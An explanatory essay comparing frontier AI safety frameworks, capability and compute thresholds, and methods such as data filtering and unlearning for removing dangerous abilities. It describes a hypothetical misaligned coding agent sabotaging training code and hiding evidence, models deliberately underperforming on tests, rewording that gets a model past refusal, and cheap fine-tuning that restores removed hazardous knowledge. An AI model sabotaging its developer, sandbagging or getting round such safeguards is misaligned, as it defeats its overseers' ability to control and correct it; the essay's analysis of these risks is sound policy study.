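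Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a model past its threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic has to match them. It does not promise to delay if a close competitor is careless. Yet it says it is preparing for this situation, on the grounds that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. The argument may be right, but if several companies each made it about the others, none would stop.

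Anthropic's actions since then partly answer the critics. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met one of its new goals almost three months early by developing an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. But Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up. The policy leaves the company free to pause and resume releases whenever it sees fit.

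Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of development. Anthropic also plans a separate framework on pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed July's version 3.4 as its current policy, the ninth version in less than three years.

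### Ability to help with weapons, opportunity for sabotage

The main table in version 3.4 has four rows, defined in a column headed "Capability or usage threshold". The two rows on chemical and biological weapons are defined by what a model can do. The row on known weapons, which Anthropic already applies to Mythos 5, concerns helping people with a basic technical education. The row on novel weapons concerns a well-funded team that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches that threshold if the team could use it in place of the specialist, from design to deployment, for a weapon that might do as much harm as COVID-19.

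Even these thresholds depend partly on facts about people. If thousands of specialists were available for hire, the same model would add less to what the team could do. Anthropic holds part of the comparison constant by assuming that the best AI models available are those of 2023. Otherwise, each new model would be compared with its predecessor and would look harmless.

The row on misaligned systems (AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend) differs because it is partly a *usage threshold*, a trigger that depends on how much people rely on a system and what it can access. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act independently and deceive. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that a system could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of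 a later global catastrophe.

Suppose the web shop and the AI company run their coding agents on the same model. An agent acting against its operator could lose orders or leak customers' addresses at the shop. At the AI company, where the agent writes training code and analyses safety tests, it could alter the next model and hide the evidence. Only the AI company's agent comes near the threshold, although testing the model would give the same result in both places. Anthropic expects the row to apply first to systems used extensively inside major AI companies.

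A company can cross a usage threshold without training a new model, for example by connecting the agent to more systems or if its engineers gradually stop reading the agent's changes. It can also go back below the threshold by withdrawing access, whereas cutting off one customer doesn't change a model's ability to help with weapons. But the policy gives no numbers for "highly relied on" or "extensive access", and reliance grows through many small decisions that nobody thinks of as a release. To notice that it had crossed the threshold, a company would need to track how it uses its models as well as what they can do.

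At first, a developer might simply show that its system is incapable of irreversible sabotage. As that becomes harder to argue, Anthropic recommends some combination of dividing up access inside the company, reviewing code, monitoring the system and gathering evidence that it isn't inclined to deceive. Most of these measures restrict what the system can access or do unobserved, whatever its task.

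### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks after Anthropic did. OpenAI published its first in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework* in May 2024. The versions compared here are OpenAI's second, from April 2025, and Google DeepMind's third, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
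|---|---|---|---|
| What the company tracks | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned systems; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; on a more exploratory basis, models that might undermine human control |
| What triggers safeguards | Ability, or a mix of ability, reliance and access | "High" or "Critical" ability | A "critical capability level", with early-warning tests meant to flag it in advance |
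| Whether internal use counts | Yes, in risk reports, if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already covered | Yes, for significant internal agents; "Critical" ability requires safeguards during development | Yes, for large-scale internal use of models at the advanced AI research levels |

The companies' lists of thresholds differ more than their general agreement would suggest. Anthropic's table has no row for cyberattacks, which the company restricts mainly through its usage policy and classifiers, while OpenAI has a threshold for the ability to carry them out. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025 because the risk did not meet its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It instead prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Google DeepMind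 added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. The same risk can therefore fall under a capability threshold at one company and a function-based limit at another, even if their models do not differ.

OpenAI's "High" level covers abilities that make existing dangers significantly worse, and its "Critical" level covers abilities that create a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, with tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working exploits for them "without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI therefore treats autonomy as part of the ability it measures. A model that knew as much about software but needed an expert's guidance at every step could fall below the Critical level.

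OpenAI has already applied this threshold. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, an unreleased model. For a Critical model, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), after the early results on Astra and a separate security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Some work on Astra continued under stricter isolation from the internet.

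It is debatable whether this amounted to the halt the framework describes. OpenAI was still gathering evidence in August and classified Astra as Critical only on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. By then it had written stricter security rules. Still, the threshold changed how the company treated a model that no customer had used. OpenAI extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, and estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

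The episode also exposed gaps in the framework. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored some training and testing that involved tools. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI says it now wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This would apply even if the model had not yet crossed a threshold.

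OpenAI may also require weaker safeguards at the same capability threshold if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

### The functions inside the thresholds

Most of these thresholds combine a function with a measure of capability. The companies start from a function, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended network, and measure how well a model could perform it. As with Mythos 5, when a model crosses the threshold, the company usually protects the whole model against theft and applies classifiers to a class of requests, sometimes with exemptions for trusted users. A halt in development goes further and stops work on everything the model might do well.

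Suppose the model behind the coding agent reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI must then secure the model's weights, even if every customer only uses the agent to repair web shops. It must also try to block requests to break into systems while still allowing requests to patch them, even though the agent finds the same memory bug for both. The capability threshold determines when the company must start sorting requests, but it doesn't make the sorting easier. A hybrid of capability thresholds and request filtering can therefore fail if the test misses the ability or if the filter misjudges a request.

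Restricting the whole model would remove the second problem, but the web shop would lose its repairs, which is a serious drawback. The companies therefore mostly respond to the lower thresholds by securing the model's weights and filtering requests. OpenAI would halt development only for Critical models that lack adequate safeguards.

### Training compute as a proxy

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the closest thing to a trigger that doesn't depend on a specific function. Under the EU AI Act, models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations are presumed to have high-impact capabilities. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also used 10^26 as the threshold for reporting duties, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

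Lawmakers favor compute thresholds because a company can calculate a model's training compute before training begins. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and achieve 40% of that in practice, would reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 289 days. Compute thresholds also don't require agreement on how to test whether a model can help make biological weapons, and a model can't change its measured compute by deliberately underperforming.

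Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's danger, because danger depends on what the model can do, and better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Anthropic's policy illustrates a year's progress with a threefold improvement in efficiency. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, the latter well below the EU's threshold. Legislators could lower the threshold each year, but it would then also cover many weak models trained by inefficient methods.

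Much of a model's ability may also come from sources other than its training compute. OpenAI observes that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities without as much training as before. A small model trained on a larger one's answers can inherit some of its skill, even though training the small model takes little compute. Tools and repeated attempts add more ability after training. The training compute figure is also the same whether a model is used to write letters or has access to a company's training code.

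A single compute threshold may not suit every kind of model. Biden's order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousand times lower than its general threshold. Its drafters evidently thought that a relatively small model could be dangerous in biology. This exception made the threshold depend partly on a model's function.

These faults matter less when compute is used only to choose which models to examine more closely. Under the AI Act, a company whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing one. Anthropic's 2024 policy scheduled tests using a related measure, *effective compute*, which also counts gains in efficiency. The policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase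 in effective compute or after six months of improvements made after the main training. A false alarm would take up Anthropic's time with unneeded tests, while a ban at the same threshold could force it to give up the model.

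## How far abilities rise together, and whether one can be removed

AI companies secure a model's weights and filter the requests it receives because the model already has a dangerous ability. They would have much less need for these safeguards if they could build a coding agent that was excellent at patching software but very bad at breaking into it. Whether they can build one depends on how closely the two abilities are connected. Some researchers study such connections by comparing the test scores of many models, and others by trying to remove one ability from a single model.

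### Scores across many models

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman attributed this to a general factor that affects all the scores. *Factor analysis*, the statistical method for finding such a factor, estimates how much of the variation among test-takers a single hidden number could explain. With twelve tests, that share would be about a twelfth, or 8%, if the tests had nothing in common, and 100% if they all measured the same thing perfectly.

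Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied the method to 591 language models and twelve tests. Scores on pairs of tests correlated at 0.73 on average, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, did the same for newer models, using scores that the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis had published by July 2026. The twelve tests covered academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents, following instructions and simulated professional work. Zhu counted the same model set to reason for longer as a separate configuration. Of the 421 configurations in the sample, 96 had taken all twelve tests. Among those 96, every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean of 0.79, and one component explained 79.4% of the variation.

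Other samples give similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that the share was 75% across 156 models and ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found 90%, but across only 19 models and five tests. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found almost 70%, with up to two smaller factors worth keeping.

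Researchers agree less about how many factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell and colleagues, 2023) found three in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these explained 82% of the variation, and none explained more than 33%. Zhu cites another analysis that found eight factors in 44 benchmarks, and notes that the number depends on both the data and the statistical rule for keeping a factor.

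The main factor also partly reflects which models are in the sample. A table that mixes small old models with large new ones will show every ability rising together, because the new ones are better at nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, adjusted scores for model size, which lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu adjusted for release date instead, and the main factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 models, however, the true fall could be anything from zero to more than 30 percentage points.

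Zhu predicted models' scores on each of twelve tests of professional work from their scores on the other eleven. A simple average accounted for 77% of the variation, and three factors raised this to 81% with the statistical methods that fitted best. None of the tests involved writing an exploit or planning a weapon, so these results support the claim about forbidden tasks only by analogy.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

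Epoch AI relies on the common factor in its Capabilities Index, which combines results from 41 benchmarks into one score per model. The index draws on *item response theory*, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so a plain average would favor those tested only on easy ones.

The method assigns each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is then

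1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI estimates these values together from all the available scores. The scores of models tested on two benchmarks show which of the two is harder, and these comparisons link benchmarks that otherwise have few models in common.

Suppose the slope is 1 and a model has a capability of 2. It should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. If another model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 50%, its capability must be 3, so the formula predicts 88% on the easier one. (In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four results before it rates a model.)

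The prediction for a test the model hasn't taken holds only if one number is enough to describe the model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found that the single score predicts benchmark results well, but they expect real ability to depend on a range of skills. They point to an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, nicknamed "Claudiness". It corresponds to strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Anthropic's Claude models. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes a model look more capable than it is.

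There is some evidence of larger gaps between abilities. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on a test of writing short programs were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with scores on a test of difficult general knowledge. This may be due to chance, since some of the study's correlations are based on as few as five models.

### What a correlation of 0.81 predicts

Imagine that patching and exploiting are two abilities, each measured so that the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, is 1. Suppose each correlates 0.9 with a common factor, G, and they share nothing else. Then

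patching = 0.9 G + p

exploiting = 0.9 G + x

where p and x are unrelated to G and to each other. The common factor contributes 0.9², or 0.81, of the variance of each ability, which leaves 0.19 for the separate part. The two abilities correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, close to the average that Zhu found between tests.

A model that is two standard deviations below average at exploiting would probably be about 1.62 standard deviations below average at patching (2 × 0.81). If the abilities follow a normal distribution, 95% of such models will be between 0.47 and 2.77 standard deviations below average at patching, and only about one in 350 will be average or better. A search through existing models is therefore unlikely to find one that patches well but can't exploit.

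The prediction is much weaker among models of similar general ability. If the standard deviation of G is half as large among this year's best models as among all models, the correlation between patching and exploiting drops to about 0.52. Among models with exactly the same G, the correlation is zero, though each ability still has a standard deviation of 0.44. A company choosing between two leading models could well find that one is clearly worse at exploits but no worse at patches.

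None of this shows what would happen if somebody altered a single model. Rich schools tend to get good results in both Latin and chemistry because money buys good teachers for both, but a school could close its Latin department without hurting its chemistry. Similarly, more computing power and data might improve both patching and exploiting even if the two have little direct connection. But if a school stopped teaching arithmetic, its chemistry results would soon suffer. To learn which comparison fits, researchers have to remove one ability from a model and test the rest.

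### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

The most direct method is to leave the dangerous material out of the model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) did this with text about dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. The filtered models did badly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, while their general abilities were unaffected. They still did badly on those questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training (*fine-tuning*) on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the kind of text that had been removed.

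That is far more resistance than other methods have achieved, since a few hundred training steps can undo most safeguards that developers add after the main training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had suitable text and knew how to fine-tune a model. This low cost matters most for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that runs its model on its own computers doesn't have to let strangers retrain it.

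Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on a narrower kind of model, which learns from the amino acid sequences of proteins. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the training data. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change what a protein does. The unfiltered models' predictions improved as the models grew, and the filtered models achieved only about 36% of that improvement for viral proteins, but 99% for other proteins. At least in this field, filtering removed much of one ability while leaving related abilities almost intact.

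The 36% is also a reason for caution, even with a margin of error from 13% to 60%. The filtered models were trained on no viral proteins, so they must have learned something about them from other proteins, some of them close relatives. Most of the damage was to predictions about retroviruses, while predictions for the family that includes influenza hardly changed. A filter that looks effective on average can therefore do little about the particular virus that worries a regulator.

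Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance in every model. Fine-tuning the largest model cost between $47 and $79, more than the smaller ones, and made it slightly worse at other proteins.

### Removing knowledge after the model has learned it

A company that uses filtering would have to train a second model to offer a dangerous ability to vetted customers. *Unlearning* instead adjusts the parameters of a finished model. A common version, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model so that dangerous text pushes its internal signals in a random direction, while its signals for other text stay as they were.

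Other methods confine the dangerous knowledge to a part of the model that the developer can remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov and colleagues (2025) reserve some parameters for this knowledge before training. Text labelled as dangerous updates only those parameters. When the model trains on ordinary text, the reserved parameters are set to zero so that the model learns to work without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero permanently.

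Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model separate removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching modules on or off produces many versions of one model, each with different knowledge. The results came close to those of separately filtered models, which would have needed five times as much compute to train. The gap between what a version kept and what it lost widened as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

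The modules also had an advantage over filtering when labels were missing. In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data. A filter treats unlabelled text as harmless, so the filtered model still learned the unwanted fields, as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The model with its modules switched off knew them only as well as an ordinary model does after 60%. Much of the unlabelled dangerous text had apparently still trained the module that already specialised in it.

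Those models learned in separate compartments from the start. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead moved dangerous knowledge into new parts of three existing open-weight models. All three are *mixture-of-experts* models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. They added eight experts to each mixture-of-experts layer, copied from the experts that the router chose more often for dangerous text than for ordinary text. They then trained the model so that dangerous text changed only the new experts and ordinary text changed only the old ones. Finally, they deleted the new experts and used a light round of RMU to remove the dangerous knowledge that remained.

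The table gives their results for one of the models, Qwen3.5. The biology and cybersecurity scores come from multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. "Later training" means fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Percentage of correct answers | Original model | RMU alone | Removable experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, after removal | 83.2 | 44.1 | 32.4 |
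| Hazardous biology, after later training | 84.0 | 78.3 | 42.8 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, after removal | 57.6 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| Hazardous cybersecurity, after later training | 55.3 | 40.6 | 27.3 |
| General knowledge, after biology removal and later training | 82.2 | 82.0 | 78.7 |
| General knowledge, after cybersecurity removal and later training | 82.2 | 82.2 | 81.3 |

The later training contained no life-science material, yet the model treated with RMU alone regained most of its biology knowledge. It can hardly have relearned the subject from unrelated instructions, so RMU had probably hidden the knowledge without deleting it. A customer who fine-tuned such a model to answer letters could accidentally restore the dangerous knowledge.

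Deleting experts worked better, but not equally well in all three models. In another model, Intern-S2, the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0% during the same later training. An attacker would train on biology texts rather than ordinary instructions, so the 42.8% in the table is not an upper limit.

### What removal costs permitted work

Removing biology from Qwen3.5 lowered its general knowledge score from 82.4% to 77.2% before the later training. According to Jin and colleagues, ten subjects in biology and health accounted for 57% to 75% of the decrease across the three models, though they make up only 15% of the questions. For Qwen3.5, this works out to a drop of roughly 20 to 26 percentage points on those subjects, which a medical student would notice but a shop owner wouldn't.

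Removing cybersecurity knowledge from a third model, Gemma 4, did damage that was harder to foresee, cutting its score on school mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Later training reversed almost all of the drop, so a developer who tested the model only after that training would have missed it.

People whose permitted work is closest to the forbidden kind, such as vaccine researchers and maintainers of software libraries, therefore lose the most. Roland and colleagues accept that there may be no method that cleanly separates a wanted ability from an unwanted one when the two overlap heavily. With removable modules, a company can at least give researchers the full model and everyone else the reduced one, but it must then decide who counts as a researcher.

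### Where Mythos's hacking skill came from

Finding and exploiting software flaws is a harder case, and most of the recent evidence comes from Anthropic's models. In March 2026, the company still described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The following month, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

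Anthropic attributes this leap to general progress and not to explicit training, so it is evidence that the ability to exploit software can grow very quickly without training aimed at it. Anthropic had not tried to keep the ability out, and the model's general training data presumably included a great deal about computer security, so the leap isn't evidence that the ability is impossible to remove.

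Anthropic tried to hold back cyber ability in some later models. According to ITPro, the company said it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz described the result as similar cyber ability to Opus 4.6 and better general ability. This is consistent with partial success, but it is hard to say how much the effort contributed without an otherwise identical model trained in the usual way for comparison.

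For Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 the company took the simpler course of avoiding training on cyber tasks. Cyber ability still rose substantially from the one to the other, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, which attributes the rise to the newer model being more capable in general. The detailed results from July 2026 show where it rose most:

| Test, with safeguards off | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
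|---|---|---|---|
| Share of open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete takeovers among those targets | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. This matches the worked example, in which two models of similar general ability differ in one skill. But Opus 5 produced six times as many Firefox exploits as its predecessor, so avoiding cyber training did not stop its ability to exploit flaws from growing. The Firefox test left out some of the browser's normal defences, which makes all three models look more dangerous than they would be against an ordinary user's computer.

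The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 mostly disappeared in simulated attacks on whole networks. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose findings Anthropic reproduces, judged an early version of Opus 5 to be about as capable as Mythos 5. This early version completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts. The simulated networks contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a patient attacker who planned well may have had less need for new exploits.

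The comparison suggests that finding flaws is more closely tied to ordinary programming than exploiting them is. Anthropic has set its filters for Opus 5 accordingly, letting anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but blocking requests to write exploits. The comparison can't show that the training choice caused the gap in exploit-writing, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may differ in many other ways.

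### Knowledge and skill

Weapons biology is easier to remove than the skill of finding memory bugs because much of it consists of specific facts, such as which strain to use or how to keep an agent stable. A classifier can recognise documents that contain these facts, and few other tasks require the facts. A model can learn to find memory bugs from any program that handles memory, and from any discussion of why such a program crashed. Even if a developer deleted every article about exploits, the model might still read code closely enough to see what an unusual input would do.

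The cybersecurity results of Jin and colleagues seem to contradict this, because removal worked at least as well there as in biology, but they used multiple-choice questions, which measure what a model knows about attacks more than whether it can carry one out. None of their tests of general ability required the model to write or repair software. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text in each field, which is also quite different from patching a library. Their Lisp module does suggest that a programming skill can be isolated when its training text is easy to recognise, as Lisp code is. But code that teaches a model to exploit memory errors looks much like code that teaches it to fix them.

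Making a biological weapon takes skill as well as knowledge, so the contrast isn't absolute. Somebody has to work out why a culture died or a procedure failed, and a model could help with that by general reasoning about laboratory work. If a filtered model can search the web, it may also find the missing facts there and use them, unless its developer restricts what it can look up.

In a better test for software, researchers would take two copies of one coding agent and remove everything to do with exploits from one of them. They would then ask both to patch the same libraries and attack the same programs, before and after further training. If the altered agent patched as well as the other copy and stayed bad at attacks, a company could refuse the break-in without having to judge who was asking. The ability to make training code run faster would probably be harder to remove, because it uses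 the same programming skills as making a web shop run faster.

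## The argument that limits by function do not hold

If developers can't remove a forbidden skill without damaging permitted work, they have to rely on rules about what people may do with the model. Put together, the main criticisms of such rules form an argument with five premises:

1. The same competence serves permitted and forbidden tasks.
2. A function-based limit leaves that competence in place.
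3. What makes a task forbidden often lies in its purpose or later use, which the act does not show.
4. People can redescribe a forbidden job as permitted work, or build it from permitted parts.
5. Both problems grow as models take on longer jobs.

The conclusion is that a function-based limit weakens as models improve.

Because one capability serves every task, a model limited to some tasks is still able to do the forbidden ones. That alone doesn't make the limit fail, since almost every law leaves people able to break it. The limit fails if the people who enforce it can't tell forbidden work from permitted work because its purpose is hidden or it is described as something else. Longer jobs are said to make this worse over time, but harm can grow even if enforcement stays equally good. Suppose a filter always lets through 1% of requests for break-ins. If models succeed in 2% of those attempts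 one year and 80% a few years later, the same number of requests will produce 40 times as many successful break-ins.

### Knives

The evidence that the same capability serves both kinds of task is stronger for software than for biology. But someone could accept this premise and still deny that it matters, since people have always lived with tools that serve both good and bad purposes.

Coglianese and Crum use the example of knives. The same kitchen knife can dice a tomato, open a parcel or injure someone. Many governments restrict the size or form of the knives people may carry in public, and airports keep almost all knives out of the cabin. Surgeons need a licence, hospitals count their instruments so that none stays inside a patient, and youth camps set age limits. Anyone who stabs another person faces criminal charges. Only the rule about size resembles a capability threshold. The others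 depend on where the knife is, who holds it or what happened, and they work without changing what the knife can do.

However, physical limits make these rules much more effective. An attacker with a knife has to stand next to the victim, can stab only one person at a time and may not get away, whereas someone with a coding agent can attack many machines at once from another country. Coglianese and Crum add that a general-purpose model is like a Swiss army knife that can lengthen or reshape its own blade to suit the job, so a rule like the one about size would help little. They favour *management-based regulation*, which requires companies to identify the risks of their own products, plan for them and submit the plans to auditors. This is sensible for a product with countless uses, but the company still has to decide which uses to forbid and how to recognise them.

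### Licensed professions

Human professionals also keep the ability to do what their rules forbid. A pharmacist knows which doses are fatal, and a locksmith could open the neighbours' doors. If society can trust them with these skills, perhaps it can trust a model with its own.

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) consider licensing medical AI much as doctors are licensed. US regulators have cleared more than 1,000 medical AI tools as devices, mostly for narrow tasks, but that process is poorly suited to a model with many skills. According to a summary of the proposal by Penn LDI, a health policy institute, a system would first pass the equivalent of a doctor's board examinations and then work under supervision, as in a residency. Its licence would list approved functions, the patients it may serve and how independently it may act. Hospitals could withdraw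 particular privileges, and a board could suspend the licence.

Alon Bergman, who co-wrote a similar proposal, gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors. To work there, a model would have to match or beat the median human score on the US medical licensing examination. A model that passed might take patients' histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician. The proposal thus limits a model's functions even after it passes a test of ability. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model bill for American states, uses the medical profession's existing boundary, covering patient-specific work that would count as practising medicine if a licensed person did it.

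The comparison is flawed because doctors stay within their licences to protect their registration, years of training and income, not because they lack other skills. A model has no registration, career or income to lose, and the person using it may be anonymous. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) discusses registration and identification for autonomous agents. This would give an agent a name that others could check, but penalties would still have to deter the person or company behind it.

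Licensing medical AI looks feasible because the clinic behind it is licensed and keeps records. Some medical functions are also easy to recognise. Utah is trying out a system from Doctronic that prescribes some medication by itself. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, calls this arrangement a "flawed regulatory playbook", but a state can still check a limit on prescribing, because each prescription names a drug and a patient and a pharmacy has to fill it. A limit on medical advice would be much harder to check, since advice about a friend's illness looks like advice about one's own.

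### Purposes that the act does not show

In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain how the purpose of a request can be hidden from a model. Their main example is phishing, in which an email tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The harm is in the web page or attachment, which the model writing the email never sees. To refuse all phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write emails. Similarly, a model can't tell whether an essay question is somebody's homework.

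When a model tries to judge purpose, small differences in wording can affect the result. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, gave OpenAI's o3 model two requests for the same figures about setting off a pyrotechnic charge remotely. It fully answered the one that sounded like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tested models on sets of prompts with the same task but different stated intents. Some models looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently within a set, or changed their answer after a minor paraphrase.

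OpenAI responded by relying less on the user's intent and judging the answer instead. Yuan and colleagues describe the method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. In training, the model's reward is the answer's helpfulness multiplied by its safety, each scored from 0 to 1. Suppose a detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The detailed answer earns 0.2 and the general one 0.6, so the model learns to give the general one. On about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic, a model trained this way was safer on dual-use requests than an otherwise similar model trained to refuse, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

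This is a good reply to questions that a general explanation can answer, but it is less helpful to a maintainer who needs working code or a professional who runs firework displays and needs the exact figures. GPT-5 withheld the figures and suggested that a professional consult the manufacturer. The method avoids guessing at purpose by limiting detail for everyone, so it is more like a capability threshold applied to single answers.

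It can also be hard to tell whether the limit worked. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) found that a model can decline a request and still give detailed guidance on building a surveillance system in the same response. A company that counted refusals would count that response as a success.

### Functions that leave a trace

The premise about hidden purpose is much weaker for functions that end in an act other people can observe.

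| Function | What others can observe | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing a weapon | The shot, and the orders and logs if the army shares them | The armed force, by requiring a person's approval |
| Moving money | A transfer between accounts | The bank |
| Prescribing a drug | A prescription | The pharmacy |
| Making a biological weapon | Little during planning, then orders for materials and equipment | Suppliers |
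| Breaking into a computer | Unusual activity, which may come to light late | The computer's owner |
| Combining records to follow a person | Usually nothing that the person would notice | Whoever holds or sells the records |
| Speeding up AI training | Code changes and computing logs inside the company | Mainly the company itself |

Even a clear trace may not show everything that a rule depends on. A bank can see that an agent has sent money but not whether the invoice was genuine, and a witness can see that a drone has fired but not whether a person chose the target. This makes "the agent may not make payments" easier to enforce than "the agent may not commit fraud". The ban on payments also stops legitimate ones, but the shop owner can approve those by hand, which takes a few minutes a day.

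When a maintainer and a stranger each use a model to search for a memory bug, no recorded step distinguishes one search from the other. The difference appears only when somebody publishes a patch or attacks a machine, and by then the model has already found the bug.

### Defending at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where an attacker uses its output. Email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. McDermid, Jia and Habli, engineers at the University of York, make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025). They call safety work on the model itself "upstream" and the traditional study of a system in its setting "downstream".

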